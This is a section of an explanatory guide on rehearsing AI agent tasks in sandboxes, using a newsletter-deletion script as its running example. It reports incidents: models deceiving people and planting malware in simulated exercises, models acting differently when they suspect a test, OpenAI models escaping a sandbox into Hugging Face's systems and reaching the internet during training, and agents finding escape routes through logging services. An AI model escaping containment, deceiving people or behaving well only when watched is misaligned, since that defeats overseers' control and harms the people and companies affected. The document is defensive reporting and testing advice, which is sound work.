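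### Trials that differ from the real job

Even a sandbox with the right boundary can give the wrong answer if the trial is unlike the real job. Three differences could each spoil the newsletter test:

- **Clean data.** Every test address is in lower case. In the real files, one person subscribed as `ana@example.org` and unsubscribed as `Ana@example.org`. The script treats these as different people and keeps mailing her.
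- **Missing load.** A test with ten recipients finishes at once. The live mail service accepts 100 messages a minute, so 3,800 take 38 minutes, and a script that gives up after ten minutes leaves 2,800 people without a newsletter.
- **Different permissions.** The agent tests the script as an administrator. The live account can change the subscriber file but can't write to the log folder, so the script deletes the addresses and then fails before it sends anything.

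An account is more dangerous if it has more permissions in production than in the sandbox, because a faulty command that the sandbox blocked would then succeed.

An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. To study the four incidents, Anthropic built simulated exercises whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or planting malicious software, in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1 and 31% for Opus 5. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. Because this was correct, some of these runs may show how a model behaves when it recognises a test rather than what it would do to a real company.

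The rates are probably also too high because the program running the exercises actively tried to provoke bad behaviour. A test can also make a model look better than it is, if the model behaves well only when it suspects that somebody is watching. Counting how often a model mentions a test doesn't reliably show how often it suspects one. According to Anthropic, evaluations in the Mythos 5 system card, its published report on the model, show that models don't always write down everything they are thinking. The later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 still sometimes reason in the biased way seen in the incidents, though much less often than older models.

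For most rehearsals an ordinary user runs, it matters little whether the agent suspects a test. A script that deletes the wrong 3,800 addresses from a copy does so whatever the agent suspected when it wrote the script. Recognition matters when the trial is meant to show how the agent will choose, as when a company watches an agent answer 50 invented customers before letting it answer real ones. Good behaviour in such a trial is weaker evidence than a correct deletion on a copy. OpenAI's long-running model had gone through the usual evaluations before staff used it, but even limited real use revealed kinds of failure that those evaluations had missed. Committing the files or messages produced in the trial, rather than running the agent again, avoids much of the problem.

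### How OpenAI tested its own boundary

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then reduced standing privileges in its research environments, removed shared services that might be vulnerable and isolated untrusted code more strongly, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI also cut connections to the internet, except some for metrics, logging and authentication.

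On 20 September, a model in training that was supposed to search for information offline got past the restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI had written a safety case, a structured argument that the run was safe. In a statement quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, the company said this safety case "assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The safety case also assumed that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded.

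The monitoring worked, and a person acknowledged the alert. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI also had AI agents attack its training environments to look for weaknesses. The agents found flaws in almost every service it had kept, which gave them limited forms of internet access. Testing the boundary can reveal more than reading a list of permitted connections, because few people would think of a logging service as a way out of a sandbox. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* also reports escapes from hardened virtual machines and communication between supposedly isolated tasks.

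OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that the Hugging Face incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. The company said it now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Sandboxes restrict what a model may do, virtual machines separate its work from the underlying computer, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to get out. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

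The company also moved the emergency stop out of the research code. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes the new system, Control Room. Each job gets an identifier, and the servers that run the model check with Control Room whether that job may continue. If a monitor or a person ends the job, the servers reject its later requests, so the stop doesn't depend on each researcher's program to carry it out. If Control Room itself fails, the servers reject every request.

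The stop takes up to 35 seconds, which would have been too slow for PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine. Control Room stops only the model's output, so a deletion script that the agent has already started could keep running. The harness also needs a way to end running commands.

OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research environments had brought "great cost and delays", and it had to decide separately for each kind of work whether that work could safely resume. The wider monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. The evidence that the new boundary holds comes from OpenAI's own tests and applies mainly to models no better at escaping than the ones that attacked the boundary. A stronger model could find a gap they missed, so OpenAI has to keep repeating the tests.

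A team with one newsletter script needs far less. It can run the checklist and then ask an agent to send a message out of the sandbox by any route it can find. The sandbox may fail this test, so the team should first remove every real key and recipient and tell the agent that the only permitted target is a mail server the team owns. If a message arrives there, the team knows that the sandbox lets messages out, and no subscriber has received anything.
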